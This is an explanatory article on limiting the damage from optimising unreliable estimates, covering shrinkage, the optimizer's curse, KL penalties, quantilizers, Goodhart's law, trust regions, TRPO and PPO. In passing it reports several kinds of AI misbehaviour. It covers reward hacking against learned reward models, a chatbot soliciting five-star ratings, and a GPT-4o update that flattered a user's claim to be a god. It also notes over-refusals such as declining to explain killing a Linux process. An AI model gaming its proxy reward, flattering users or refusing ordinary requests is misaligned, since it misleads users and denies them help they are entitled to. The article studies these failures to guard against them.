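# How far to act on unreliable evidence: caution in trust regions, KL penalties, quantilizers, offline reinforcement learning and shrinkage

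## What goes wrong when a system acts on unreliable evidence?

When estimates contain errors, a system that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that is overestimated. Statistics, machine learning and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend) offer several ways to limit the damage. Most involve staying near something familiar, and each reduces some errors but does little about others. Empirical-Bayes shrinkage pulls noisy estimates towards an average. A trust region limits the size of each training step. A KL penalty penalizes a system for drifting from a fixed starting behaviour. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options that people already trust. Conservative offline reinforcement learning lowers the estimated value of actions that are poorly covered by a fixed dataset.

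### The basic terms

Suppose a retailer runs a chatbot for household questions, and a customer asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The chatbot could give many answers, and its *policy* is the rule that assigns each one a probability. Its *base policy* is the policy it had before the retailer tried to improve it. People have watched the chatbot work under the base policy, so they know roughly how good and how bad its answers get. Papers also call the base policy the reference policy, the behaviour policy or the base distribution.

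The retailer wants the carpet to end up clean and undamaged. The *true reward* is a number that measures this outcome. The retailer cannot observe it because most customers never report back, so it has to use a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the true one.

For chatbots, the proxy usually comes from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow questions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to give answers scores that predict those judgements. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

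Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without retraining the chatbot. It draws N answers from the base policy and sends the customer the one with the top score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that performance can get worse once N passes a critical threshold, because a larger draw is more likely to include the rare answers that the reward model badly overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in performance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

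Researchers call the failure *reward hacking*, but they define it differently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the term only when increasing the proxy reduces true reward below that of the base policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to any decline in true reward while the proxy and the distance from the base policy keep rising. A chatbot that goes from 60 good answers in a hundred to 80, then falls to 70, counts as hacked only under the wider definition. The narrower definition is more useful when the choice is between optimizing the proxy and keeping the base policy unchanged.

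### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Suppose the chatbot has only two answers to the wine question, "blot with cold water" and "cover with salt". The base policy gives each answer half the time, while the new policy gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The *density ratio* of an answer is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy.

| Answer | Base policy | New policy | Density ratio | Natural log of ratio |
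|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.588 |
| Salt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.609 |

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of the density ratio, weighting each answer by its probability under the new policy:

KL = 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) ≈ 0.37

*Chi-squared divergence* is the average density ratio itself, with the same weights, minus one:

chi-squared = 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.64

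Both are zero when the policies are identical. They are commonly called distances, though neither is one in the strict mathematical sense, because swapping the two policies generally changes the value.

KL and chi-squared treat rare answers very differently. Suppose the base policy gives some odd answer once in a thousand times and the new policy gives it half the time, with the probabilities of all other answers scaled down evenly. KL is then about 2.8 and chi-squared about 249. If the base policy instead gave that answer once in a million times, chi-squared would rise to roughly 250,000, but KL would rise only to about 6.2 because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) cites work arguing that a KL penalty can, for this kind of reason, be too weak to prevent reward hacking.

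Best-of-N can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produced it, so it can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. Gao and colleagues use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for its KL divergence from that model, which gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

### Four sources of unreliability

Random noise is the mildest problem with evidence. Two people comparing the same pair of answers may disagree, and one person may judge the pair differently at different times. The noise averages out with enough judgements. Until then, the top answer in a long list probably ranks first partly by luck, so it tends to be worse than its score suggests. This is called the optimizer's curse.

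Thin coverage is a shortage of evidence about one kind of case. If all the answers that people compared were between 50 and 300 words long, the reward model will still score an answer of 3,000 words, but that score is an extrapolation. Another million comparisons of short answers would hardly improve it, though a few hundred comparisons of long ones might.

More data doesn't fix a proxy that is systematically wrong. People comparing answers about a carpet, for example, read them on a screen and never see the carpet. If a confident tone sways them, a reward model that predicts their judgements perfectly will give confident answers high scores. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between a reward model and its labels from the gap between those labels and what people actually intend, and their experiments cover only the first gap. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows what the second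 can look like. The updated model endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert points out that preference data can reinforce this kind of agreement when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

Finally, someone or something may distort the feedback. The maker of a stain remover pays for favourable ratings, or the chatbot ends each reply by asking for five stars. The more the retailer relies on the ratings, the more there is to gain by distorting them, so the error depends on how the ratings are used. Collecting more ratings through the same channel can make the problem worse.

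These sources overlap with a better-known classification. Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, usually circulates in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four kinds:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. This is what noise does.
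- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Thin coverage is the usual reason nobody noticed beforehand.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but acting on the proxy does not move the goal. Carrying an umbrella will not make it rain, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, put it.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

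Answer length can fail as a measure of quality in more than one of these ways. The failure is extremal if longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better at some length beyond it. It is causal if well-informed answers happen to be long, so padding an answer adds words but no information. Both examples come from Gao and colleagues.

The sources match the kinds only roughly. Manheim and Garrabrant would class a wind gauge that reads low above its design speed as an extremal case, but its fault is a systematic error that occurs only above that speed, and more readings from the same gauge would not reveal it. When a teacher alters grades, the feedback is corrupt whoever relies on it, but they call the case causal if the teacher relies on the grades and adversarial if the teacher answers to someone else who does.

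The classification is also informal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says that it draws useful distinctions but does not fully formalise them. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a result that bears directly on how much caution is worthwhile. They show that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. With some tails, pushing the measure further does not help the goal, and with long enough tails it does harm.

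According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four kinds tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation increases. If they are right, a trial run with gentle optimisation mostly tests how the system handles noise, and passing it is little evidence about the other three kinds.

### The template

Distance from the base policy matters because the base policy's answers are where the evidence came from. Suppose the retailer knows the reward model's mean squared error over those answers. Under the new policy each error counts in proportion to its density ratio, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then caps the average error:

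average error under new policy ≤ √((1 + chi-squared) × mean squared error)

The cap is 1.28 times the root-mean-square error under the base policy for the move from 50/50 to 90/10, and nearly 16 times that error for the one-in-a-thousand answer that the new policy gives half the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable whatever the selection method. They measure how well the base policy covers a good comparison policy by the average density ratio between the two, which is chi-squared plus one. For any selection method, and any value of that ratio from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case where the method falls short of the comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(average density ratio × mean squared error). Both results need the error measured against the true reward. A developer can normally measure it only against labels, and that measurement does not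 account for a systematically wrong proxy.

The methods in question mostly fill in one template, which is to choose the policy that maximises

estimated value − caution coefficient × (distance from the base policy, or uncertainty)

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the version that uses expected reward and KL divergence as common across many reinforcement-learning approaches. Lambert reports that KL was still the most popular penalty in human-feedback training as of 2026.

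Filling in the template takes several decisions, including the choice of starting point, or base policy. For a chatbot, this is usually the model after it has been trained to follow instructions, and sometimes a later checkpoint. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), outputs that are unlikely under the base policy are more likely to be subject to reward hacking. Choosing the base policy therefore means judging which behaviour to trust.

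The designer must also choose how to measure distance from the reference policy, because the effect of the caution coefficient depends on that measure. Suppose the reference policy says "blot" and "salt" equally often, their estimated values are 1 and 0, and the coefficient is 1. With no penalty, the best policy always says "blot". With a KL penalty it says "blot" about 73% of the time, and with a chi-squared penalty 62.5%. The result also depends on which aspects of the policies are compared. Two driving policies may steer almost identically and still end up on different roads, so Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance over the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes.

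Designers can set the penalty coefficient by hand, derive it from data with a formula, or base it on the system's own estimate of how reliable its feedback is. The last option is risky because the system's behaviour may then affect how strongly the penalty constrains it. Setting the value by hand is also difficult. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a quantilizer's trusted distribution comes from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk. They warn that loosening the setting will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

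### What caution costs

Setting the coefficient very high returns the base policy, faults included. At moderate settings, the penalty is much smaller for dropping a bad answer than for promoting a rare good one. Suppose one base-policy answer in fifty recommends bleach, which ruins wool. Dropping that answer altogether adds only about 0.02 to either divergence, so any moderate penalty allows it. Now suppose the base policy recommends an excellent treatment only once in a thousand answers. Giving that answer half the time adds 2.8 to the KL divergence or 249 to chi-squared, exactly as much as promoting a worthless answer of equal rarity. Because the penalty depends only on the probabilities, it cannot distinguish an excellent new answer from one that merely scores well. Best-of-N has a similar limitation. *Best-of-Tails* notes that such methods work only if the base policy already gives good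 answers a reasonable share of its probability.

Caution here means staying close to a base policy, which is different from giving timid answers. A policy that refuses everything may be very far from its base. Some chatbots in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, and Lambert lists such refusals among the signs of over-optimisation.

The right amount of caution depends on the quality of the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable distance penalty from the proxy reward gives a guaranteed lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when proxy and true reward correlate more strongly over the base policy's behaviour. In practice, a good setting can be hard to find. In some of their test environments, they struggled to tune a penalty on action probabilities to prevent hacking while still allowing a meaningful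 improvement over the base policy.

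## How far should a noisy estimate be pulled back towards the average?

If random noise is the only flaw in the evidence, a short formula gives the right amount to shrink an estimate towards the average of similar cases. Noisy estimates shrink more than precise ones.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the retailer is choosing between three new versions of its chatbot, all exactly as good as the current one. It tests each version on some customers, and each result has a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Each result is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true improvement, which is 0. But the retailer will adopt the version with the highest result, and the highest of three such results averages 0.85, so on average it will overestimate the improvement by 0.85.

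Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and illustrated it with three equally good options. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. The table shows this for three options with evenly spaced true values and the same errors. The figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding a mistake in their simulation. The original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

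| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The retailer may have chosen well, but a naive estimate of the chosen option's value is too optimistic, as Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*. This matters if switching versions costs money, because a retailer expecting a gain of 0.85 might pay more to switch than the real gain is worth.

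### The shrinkage factor

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the retailer knew beforehand. Say that the true values of new versions vary around an average m, the *prior mean*, with standard deviation t. A test result equals the true value plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The retailer wants a corrected estimate of the form

corrected estimate = m + w × (test result − m)

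where w is between 0 and 1. A large w lets in more of the test error, while a small w ignores more of the real difference between this version and the average. The mean squared error of the corrected estimate is the sum of the two effects:

w²s² + (1 − w)²t²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives ws² = (1 − w)t², so the best w is t²/(t² + s²). The rule is therefore

posterior mean = prior mean + [t²/(t² + s²)] × (estimate − prior mean)

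If the true values and the errors both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, this is exactly the average true value among versions with that test result. For other distributions, it is only the best correction that uses a fixed fraction. The fraction t²/(t² + s²) is called the *shrinkage factor*. A factor of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a factor of 0 replaces it with the average. Some papers instead use the name for s²/(t² + s²), the weight on the average.

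Shrinkage can change which option looks best. Take a prior mean of 0 and t = 1, and compare a quick test of version A with a careful test of version B:

| Version | Estimate | Measurement error s | Shrinkage factor | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 0.96 |

B is the better bet, even though A has a much higher score. If both tests had s = 2, the results would shrink to 0.6 and 0.24, and A would stay ahead. When the errors are equal, shrinkage always preserves the ranking, because every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the same point. It can still change the decision if there is a third version with a known value of 1, which is below A's raw score of 3 but above its corrected score of 0.6.

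Even unbiased estimates need this correction. If a test is unbiased, its results average out to the true value when it is repeated on one version. The retailer instead needs its prediction for versions scoring 3 to match what those versions are really worth on average. With t = 1 and s = 1, the best of three test results averages 1.20, and the version behind it is really worth 0.60 on average. The shrinkage factor is 0.5, so the corrected prediction also averages 0.60 and the average disappointment is zero. Shrinkage aims to be right on average, unlike the lower confidence bounds common in offline reinforcement learning, which are deliberately low.

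### Learning the average and the spread from the data

The rule requires m and t, and the retailer may not know either. In the 1950s Herbert Robbins proposed a solution called *empirical Bayes*. In ordinary Bayesian statistics the analyst fixes the prior distribution before seeing any data, but in empirical Bayes the analyst estimates it from the data, as Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *EBPO*. The average of all the estimates is used for m. Their variance should be about t² + s², since real differences and errors both spread them out, so subtracting s² gives an estimate of t².

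A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's post describes a game to try this on, in which the aim is to pick the fullest of ten boxes of gold coins. The first box's label, 50, is exact. The labels on the other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5.0 for real differences between boxes. The shrinkage factor is therefore 5.0/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4. That makes the box marked 50 the better choice, which is correct, because the other nine boxes each held 45 coins.

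The margin was small, though. With only nine boxes, the variance of the labels is uncertain by about 36 in either direction. If the estimate of t² had been 40, the value for the box marked 60 would have shrunk only to about 53, and that box would have come first. Empirical Bayes works much better with hundreds of cases than with nine.

The subtraction can also give a negative number. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (Yu, Kothawade and colleagues, 2025) replaces a negative result with zero. Han and colleagues skip the subtraction, so they overestimate t and their correction is milder than the formula's.

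A theorem by Charles Stein and Willard James, from 1956 and 1961, supports shrinkage without assuming any prior distribution. Take p estimates whose errors are independent and normal with the same known variance s², and choose any fixed target. In the form that Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give in *Shrinking the Variance*, the James–Stein estimator is

corrected estimate = target + [1 − (p − 2)s²/D] × (estimate − target)

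where D is the sum of the squared distances between the p estimates and the target. If p is at least 3, the expected total squared error is lower than with the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. The quantities need not even be related, which is why statisticians speak of Stein's paradox. The bracket is a shrinkage factor estimated from the data: if the true values do vary around the target with standard deviation t, then (p − 2)/D is an unbiased estimate of 1/(t² + s²). When the true values lie far from the target, D is large and the correction almost disappears.

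In the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris tested the method on baseball. They took the batting averages (the share of attempts that end in a hit) of 18 players after their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season, and predicted each player's average for the rest of the season. The group average was 0.265. Luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.066 over 45 attempts, nearly as much as the spread they observed, so the shrinkage factor was only 0.212. (They used p − 3 in place of p − 2, as is usual when the target is the average of the estimates themselves.) Roberto Clemente's early 0.400 shrank to 0.294, and he went on to hit 0.346. Over all 18 players, shrinkage cut the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022 and gave the closer prediction for 16 of them. The theorem covers only the total error, so some individual predictions can get worse.

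### Shrinkage in training language models

Several groups have recently applied the idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model attempts a problem, such as a maths question, several times, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above a *baseline*, an estimate of the model's average score on that problem, and less likely if it scores below. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, uses the average score of the model's own answers to the problem as the baseline. With only four answers, that average is very noisy.

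Zeng and colleagues shrink the estimate for each problem towards the average over all the problems in the batch, with a weight based on the same ratio of variances as the normal rule. With four answers to each of 64 problems, this raised accuracy on maths tests by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms over the same method without shrinkage. The variance of the training signal fell by 11% to 67% in four experiments. The formula put less weight on the batch average when there were more answers per problem, as it should.

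Han and colleagues shrink the baseline towards a running average of the success rate over the whole of training. This helps, for example, when the model fails every attempt at a problem. GRPO's baseline is then 0, the same as every answer's reward, so the model learns nothing from those attempts. If the long-run success rate is 0.5 and has a weight of 0.2, the baseline becomes 0.1, and training makes all the failed answers slightly less likely.

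Their results for one model, Qwen3-8B, show the gain disappearing as the number of answers per problem grows:

| Answers per problem | With shrinkage | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4% | 58.7% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 54.3% |
| 16 | 64.6% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 62.9% |

The theory predicts this pattern, but the 11-point gap at eight answers probably overstates the method's benefit. GRPO did worse with eight answers than with four, which a noisier baseline cannot explain, so the scores seem to vary by several points for other reasons.

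*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) combines a problem's own average with the history of similar problems, and reports an average of 51.7% on maths tests against 45.5% for GRPO. The weight on the history depends on how precisely the history is known. This weight rises with the number of answers per problem, whereas under the normal rule it would fall, so the result supports borrowing from similar problems more than it supports that rule.

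All these methods shrink the baseline, not the reward. Zeng and colleagues compute the baseline for each answer without using that answer's own score, so shrinkage reduces the noise in training updates without changing their average direction. If the model can exploit a flaw in the marking program, training will still push it towards doing so.

### Where the rule goes wrong

Shrinking an estimate towards a group's average requires deciding which cases belong in the group. Clemente had already won four batting titles by 1970, so a baseball fan would have shrunk his average towards that of star hitters. Han and colleagues tested the choice of group by comparing training on problems sorted by topic with training on shuffled problems. Sorting raised Qwen3-8B's score on a hard competition, AIME 2025, from 41.9% to 47.9%, but its score on an easier one, AMC 2023, fell from 87.3% to 86.3%. Zeng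 and colleagues found that mixing dissimilar problems changed the size of the benefit from shrinkage without removing it. A narrower group has a more relevant average but fewer cases from which to estimate it. Some cases, such as an answer far longer than any that people have rated, have no suitable group.

Heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare but not negligible, cause a different problem. Suppose true values have mean 0 and t = 1, and 99 tests in a hundred have an error of s = 0.5, but the hundredth comes from a broken instrument with s = 10. Nobody can tell which test is which. Bayes' rule then gives these corrections:

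| Estimate | Correct posterior mean | Fixed-fraction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 2.67 |

An estimate of 6 almost certainly comes from the broken instrument and is nearly worthless as evidence. The fixed-fraction rule, which uses the overall error variance, shrinks believable estimates too much and this one far too little. Ranking the options by score also fails, even though they all have the same error distribution, because the option that scored 3 is now a better choice than the one that scored 6. A team at the research programme AI Safety Camp reported the same pattern in *AISC team report* (2023) when the size of the error varied at random between actions. The expected true value rose with the score at first, then fell back towards the prior mean. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors have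 a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gains nothing.

Shrinkage also cannot detect a bias that all the estimates share. If every test overstates the chatbot's score by 1 point, the group average is 1 point too high and every estimate shrinks towards the wrong value. The spread of the estimates is unchanged, so the error cannot be seen in the data. The bias does not change the ranking if it is equal for all versions and the tests are equally precise, but it distorts any comparison with an option outside the group.

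A bias that differs between versions is worse. Suppose customers reward a confident tone, and true quality, the tone effect and the noise each have a variance of 1. The estimates then have a variance of 3. The retailer subtracts 1 for noise, attributes the remaining 2 to true quality, and uses a shrinkage factor of 2/3 when the correct one is 1/3. With unlimited ratings the noise disappears and the retailer's factor rises to 1, which means it doesn't shrink the estimates at all. The correct factor rises only to 1/2, because half the remaining variation comes from tone.

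### Does Bayesian updating beat Goodhart's law?

Muehlhauser presented Bayes' rule as the solution to the optimizer's curse, which is closely related to regressional Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law that noise produces. Some researchers have also hoped that a system might need no other form of caution if it kept a full probability distribution over what its designers might want and maximised the average over that distribution.

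In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian estimation overcomes regressional Goodhart. Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. If none is, a system can keep observing that its estimates are too high without ever correcting them. Demski prefers to require *calibration*, meaning that nobody can predict from the size of an estimate whether it is too high or too low. A record of past estimates and outcomes can establish calibration for ordinary scores, but not for extreme scores that have hardly ever occurred.

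Demski's other main argument is that averaging over possible accounts of what the designers want can favour a plan that does terribly on the true one. Suppose three accounts are equally likely. A cautious plan scores 0.6 on each, while a reckless plan scores 1 on two of them and 0, the lowest possible score, on the third. The reckless plan wins with an average of 0.67, even if the third account is true. Demski argues that, in the worst case, the true account needs a probability above one half to be sure of any influence.

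Stuart Armstrong, whose work prompted the post, replied that this depends on how steeply the scores fall. If losing something essential scores −5 on the third account, the reckless plan averages −1 and is not chosen. He also argued that designers can define the set of possible preferences broadly enough to include the true ones. Demski agreed that such information helps but doubted that it settles the matter. Armstrong's answer works in the example, provided the designers know in advance that some losses are catastrophic and build that into the scores.

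The AI Safety Camp team accept the central Bayesian point that a system with correct beliefs about its errors can do no better than maximise expected value. They worry that if those beliefs are incorrect, the expected value the system calculates is another proxy. Under the normal rule, an estimate of 3 with s = 2 and a true t of 1 should be pulled back to 0.6, but a system that believes t is 2 will pull it back only to 1.5. The team doubt that a further layer of beliefs about t would help, because it would need a prior of its own.

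So the disagreement is mostly about how good a prior anyone can get. For batting averages, or for chatbot versions whose results the retailer later checks, past cases supply a prior and new cases test it. A system that searches for actions unlike any on record has to rely on a prior that nobody has been able to check, especially for the actions with the highest scores. Demski is inclined to limit how hard the system optimises, and to relax the limit only as the system becomes more certain of the goal.

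## How does a trust region judge how far its own model holds?

A trust-region method sets its level of caution by checking its own predictions. It predicts how much a step will gain, tries the step, and measures the actual gain. It may lengthen the next step if the prediction was good, but must shorten it if the prediction was poor. Shrinkage needs a prior from past cases, whereas a trust-region method gets evidence about its reliability from the steps it tries.

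### The classical algorithm

Suppose the retailer's chatbot gives one-line answers, and the retailer wants to know how many words to add. The retailer can measure the average quality score at any length. It can also try slightly longer answers to find the slope, which is how fast the score rises per added word. A straight line with that slope is a simple local model of the score. The retailer relies on this model only within a certain distance of the current length. That distance is the *radius* of the trust region.

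Sun and Nocedal (2022), in *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions*, set out the algorithm with typical thresholds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Build a local model from the score, the slope and usually the curvature at the current point.
2. Find the best step within the radius, according to the model.
3. Measure the score at the new point, and divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.
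4. Halve the radius if this ratio is below 1/4, double it if the ratio is above 1/2, and otherwise leave it alone. Move to the new point if the ratio is above 0.1.

Suppose the score first rises by 0.1 points per added word, peaks at 100 added words and then falls. The table uses the formula 0.1 × words × e^(−words/100), which the retailer does not know. The retailer starts with a radius of 400 words and a straight-line model.

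| Step tried | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 400 words | 40 | 0.73 | 0.02 | Stay; radius falls to 200 |
| 0 to 200 words | 20 | 2.71 | 0.14 | Move; radius falls to 100 |
| 200 to 100 words | 1.35 | 0.97 | 0.72 | Move; radius rises to 200 |

Three trials are enough to reach the peak. The radius acts as a running estimate of how far the model is reliable, and each trial updates it.

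Shrinking the radius works because, on a smooth curve, the local model's error shrinks faster than the predicted gain. Halving a short step roughly halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to about a quarter, so the ratio of actual to predicted gain approaches 1 as the radius shrinks. With exact measurements, a small enough step always passes the test unless the slope is zero.

### How noise breaks the test

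Suppose that each measured score can be wrong by up to 1 point, and that a step's predicted and true gains are both 0.1. The difference between two scores can be wrong by up to 2 points, so the measured gain can be anything from −1.9 to 2.1. Dividing by 0.1 gives a ratio between −19 and 21, which is almost useless for judging the model. A low ratio still halves the radius, which makes the next predicted gain smaller and its ratio noisier.

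The optimizer's curse can make this worse. An algorithm tends to move to points whose scores are too high by chance, and it may store those scores for the next comparison. Suppose the stored score is 0.9 too high and new errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A step with a true gain of 0.1 will then look like a loss nine times in ten, and the radius will keep shrinking even though the model is right.

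Sun and Nocedal produced such a failure on a simple bowl-shaped function of eight variables. The starting point and first radius imply a predicted gain of about 0.02, while noise could shift the measured gain by up to 0.2. The classical algorithm's ratio fluctuated widely, and its radius shrank until the algorithm could make no significant progress. In a second test, on a function of 200 variables, the algorithm started with a very small radius and never recovered.

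Their remedy is to add the same allowance for noise to both halves of the ratio:

corrected ratio = (measured gain + r × noise bound) / (predicted gain + r × noise bound)

They set r to 2/(1 − upper threshold), which is 4 when the upper threshold is 1/2. In the example, the corrected ratio stays between (−1.9 + 4)/(0.1 + 4) = 0.51 and (2.1 + 4)/(0.1 + 4) = 1.49. This is always above 1/2, so the radius doubles every time. If the slope stays the same, five doublings raise the predicted gain to 3.2, which is large enough to detect despite the noise.

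A bad model would also pass at first. If the true gain were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the corrected ratio would lie between 0.46 and 1.44, so the radius would never shrink. The correction can't add information that a tiny step lacks, but it lets the algorithm reach a step large enough to test the model. If the model then predicts a gain of 20 and the true gain is only 2, the corrected ratio lies between 0.17 and 0.33, and the radius cannot grow.

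Because of this tolerance, the corrected algorithm can accept a step that lowers the measured score by nearly 3.6 points when the noise bound is 1. The designer also has to know the noise bound. Sun and Nocedal prove that the algorithm keeps returning to points where the slope is comparable to the noise level, but they cannot guarantee that it gets closer to the optimum. In many of their test runs, the classical version's shrinking radius helped because smaller steps fluctuated less near the solution. They still advise against relying on this, because the classical version can fail unexpectedly.

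Small steps limit the damage from a bad decision, but they also weaken the evidence about it. Suppose customer ratings have a standard deviation of 1. To detect an improvement of 0.1 at two standard errors, the retailer needs about 800 ratings for each version of the chatbot. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes about 80,000 per version, so a retailer that makes only tiny changes may never find out whether they help.

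Another remedy is to keep the steps small and measure more often. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (Binois and Larson, 2025) presents a method that jointly chooses where to measure and how many times to repeat the measurement. The motivating case was quantum computing, where preparing a circuit can take 100 to 1,000 times as many resources as reading it once. If preparation takes 100 units and a reading takes 1, a hundred readings from one preparation take 200 units, while a hundred readings that each need their own preparation take 10,100. However, repetition helps only with random errors.

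### TRPO replaces the test with a fixed limit

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects what happens next. This makes it hard to use data from an old policy to predict how a new one will perform. If a walking robot learns to lean further forward, it will end up in postures that the old policy rarely reached.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO). Their local model starts from the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average in the same situation. The model predicts the new policy's total reward as if the new policy met the same situations as the old one, equally often. This prediction includes the effect of the first choice on which the two policies differ but not the effects of later differences, so its error grows with the square of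 the probability that they differ.

They proved a limit on how wrong this prediction can be:

actual total reward ≥ predicted total reward − C × KL

KL here is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. This divergence weights the logarithms by the old policy's probabilities instead of the new one's, which makes little difference for small steps. The constant C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the size of the largest advantage and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If the advantages are known exactly, choosing the policy that maximises the right-hand side can never lower the total reward.

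The guarantee is too cautious to use. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, C is 39,600. A new policy with a KL of 0.01 would be penalized by 396, but its predicted gain could be at most 20. The formula can guarantee an improvement only when KL is below about 0.000026.

Schulman and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and set a fixed limit on KL. They used a limit of 0.01 in all their experiments and applied it to the average KL over situations because the maximum was impractical to compute. In each round, TRPO runs the current policy to collect data, estimates which direction of change looks best, and steps as far as the limit allows. It then shortens the step until the predicted reward improves and the KL is within the limit. They found that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined its performance.

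The fixed limit worked well in practice. TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and it learned to play Atari games from screen images. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to make the robots hop or walk forward, even with the best of the step sizes the researchers tried.

But TRPO's final check tests the new policy only against the local model, using data from the old policy, so it doesn't compare predicted gains with actual ones. The next round produces the rewards needed for that comparison, but TRPO keeps the KL limit at 0.01 whether the prediction was accurate or not. The limit also stays the same when the advantage estimates become noisier, and the theorem ignores errors in those estimates. However, a fixed limit cannot collapse because of a few unlucky measurements, as the classical radius can.

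### PPO and clipping

Schulman and other colleagues introduced a simpler method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in 2017. PPO limits each action separately. It uses the density ratio between the new policy and the policy that collected the latest data, and its usual objective is the average of

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

where the clipped ratio cannot go below 1 − w or above 1 + w. The clip width w is usually 0.2. Suppose the chatbot gives a good answer 10% of the time. Training has a reason to raise that probability to 12%, but the objective gains nothing from going further. For a bad answer that starts at 10%, the incentive to lower it ends at 8%.

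Clipping removes the incentive to move further from the old policy, which is weaker than forbidding it. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that clipping does not define a formal trust region, and that a policy can move arbitrarily far past the clip and fail to return. All the probabilities depend on the same network, so an update meant for one answer can change the probability of another. Once an answer's ratio has gone too far in the direction that training favoured, the objective is flat there and provides no gradient to bring the ratio back.

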